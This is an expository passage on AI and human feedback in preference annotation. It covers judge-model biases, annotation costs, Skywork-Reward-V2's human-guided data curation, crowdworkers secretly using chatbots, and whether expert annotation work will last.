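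A model can do well overall and still judge some answers for the wrong reasons. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares how people and models judge long answers with references. In some of the data, the models' choices depended on superficial features such as the answer's length or the year of a cited source. Models also differed from people in how they penalised inconsistent citations. The paper recommends giving the judging model access to the cited documents so that it can check sources as a careful annotator would.

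AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback, but the exact saving is hard to calculate. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people and models decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but discarding the work of 23 of the 41 workers raised this to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate than the crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English. Crowdworkers still cost less than students per 100 correct answers, at $59.82, but that figure must exclude the discarded work, since it is below $93.33. The models cost far less than either group, but the researchers considered a precise figure misleading. They cite another project that spent only $104 on model fees for large-scale annotation, and a warning that larger models may use more energy than human labour.

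### Sending people only some of the items

A developer can use models for most judgements and people where a human opinion is most useful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI did this with 40 million comparisons from public sources. It kept 26 million after checking, but people took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million.

That stage had eight rounds. People checked a small, varied set of comparisons, while language models labelled a larger set for training the reward model. The researchers tested the reward model on the comparisons that people had checked, then searched for others like the ones it got wrong. Language models labelled these, using similar human-checked comparisons as examples.

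The number of new comparisons depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the choice people had approved. If it got the comparison wrong, the researchers retrieved eight similar ones. Otherwise, they retrieved

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

One comparison was retrieved if the reward model was 90% confident in the correct choice, and four if it was only 60% confident. One careful human judgement could therefore direct several model judgements to an area where the reward model was weak.

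The second stage was fully automated. If the latest reward model's prediction didn't match a comparison's existing label, language models judged the comparison again. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked comparisons, helped decide which labels to keep.

The researchers tested the value of human work in a single round, where checking the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. In a further test, they varied the resources available to the annotators.

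| What annotators could use | Gain over the starting score of 71.0 |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
| Also model-written notes on the task and what a good answer needed | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and detailed guidelines | 3.2 |

The first gain is too small to mean much, because the three sets of comparisons differed by up to 0.6 points before the test. The third gain is more convincing. Annotators had to search the web to check facts and use a model to run code, but they made the final decision themselves. Annotators may add little if they see only two responses, as in many of the earlier projects, but they add much more if they can investigate them.

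Liu and colleagues call all of this human annotation, although models had helped with the best of it. The result suggests that people with tools annotate better than models alone, at least with the language models available in 2025. Newer models might narrow the gap.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reports that many systems still use some human supervision because a judging model's bias or overconfidence can distort training.

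### Annotators who secretly use chatbots

Skywork AI let its annotators consult chatbots but required them to make the decision themselves. NVIDIA banned such tools altogether. Both rules are hard to enforce, and some of Mercor's contractors have used AI to rate AI outputs. When an annotator pastes two responses into a chatbot and reports its choice, the developer pays human rates for AI feedback and records it as human. If several annotators use the same chatbot, they will also agree with one another more often, so the data will look better on a standard quality check.

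The best recent measurement of chatbot use comes from online surveys. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people in the United States in July and August 2025 to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They suspected chatbot use if someone copied a survey question and pasted in outside text, or pasted something for every open-ended question. They also counted anyone who admitted using AI.

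By this measure, 8% of participants on Prolific, a site popular with academic researchers, used a chatbot for the basic survey. On MTurk the figure was 83.7%. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together, or one person may have had several accounts.

Some answers suggested that participants had used a chatbot. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from the chatbot's website, and deleted those words before submitting the answer. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the other participants did.

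Efforts to stop participants from using chatbots had mixed results. On Prolific, the number who appeared to use one fell from four in 50 to none after the researchers asked people not to, but the drop could be chance. On MTurk, the researchers blocked copying and pasting, but estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a chatbot. Another problem was that 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation.

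These figures don't apply directly to RLHF annotators. Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of who had used a chatbot, and their participants earned $1.25 for five minutes' work and had little reason to care about the result. A trained annotator who hopes to keep a well-paid job may behave differently. Other surveys have also produced very different numbers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites one in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using a chatbot for open-ended questions, while none of Xu and Malkin's participants did.

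Chatbot use may be harder to detect in RLHF because an annotator can consult a chatbot and then click on an answer, without pasting anything back. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes an annotation project that responded to this problem by flagging anyone who copied the text they were judging. The researchers also prohibited AI use and blocked known browser agents, which can complete a task for a person. But an annotator could get around the copying check by photographing the screen, and an honest one might be flagged for copying a phrase to look it up.

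Banning chatbots may also make the work worse, since Skywork AI's annotators did best with them. A developer could instead provide an approved assistant and record how annotators use it. The developer would then know which judgements people made alone, and could check whether they ever overruled the model.

### What people still supply

Developers' public statements in 2026 suggest that they still want people for unfamiliar cases. OpenAI plans to keep human testers for attacks that develop over long conversations or use images, and Cohere asks its annotators to flag problems that its guidelines don't cover. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still regard human comparisons as a competitive advantage. These sources don't show how many hours of human work developers buy or whether the total is rising.

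The roles that Coyne distinguishes help show where a model can take over. A model can extend its designers' judgement, as Anthropic's did when it applied their principles to thousands of replies. It can also supply evidence about facts, especially if it can look them up. It can't represent the public, because on Coyne's account that authority comes from who the annotators are. That role also requires the developer to agree to be bound by the annotators' decisions. Annotators have rarely had such power so far, so the role may not create many jobs.

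One view is that the work is moving to experts because, as models master ordinary tasks, developers need people who can recognise a subtle error in a legal brief or a treatment plan. The high rates that data vendors offer doctors, lawyers and bankers fit this view. So does CriticGPT's advantage over programmers who didn't know a particular library, since a better-qualified reviewer might have caught more errors.

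The opposing view is that expert work will disappear next. McAleese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models would keep improving but human intelligence would not. Their critic model, CriticGPT, already found more bugs than experienced programmers who spent most of an hour on each task. Carolina Perez Sands, the speech pathologist who worked for Mercor, saw a model stop needing her corrections within about a week.

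For errors that someone can verify, the evidence favours the second view, because each correction an expert makes can become training data for a model that replaces that expert. The total amount of work may not fall, though, if developers keep moving into new subjects. Data vendors could show whether work is shrinking or only moving between fields by publishing the hours they pay for in each field each year. If it is only moving, hours in new fields should make up for those lost in fields that models have mastered.
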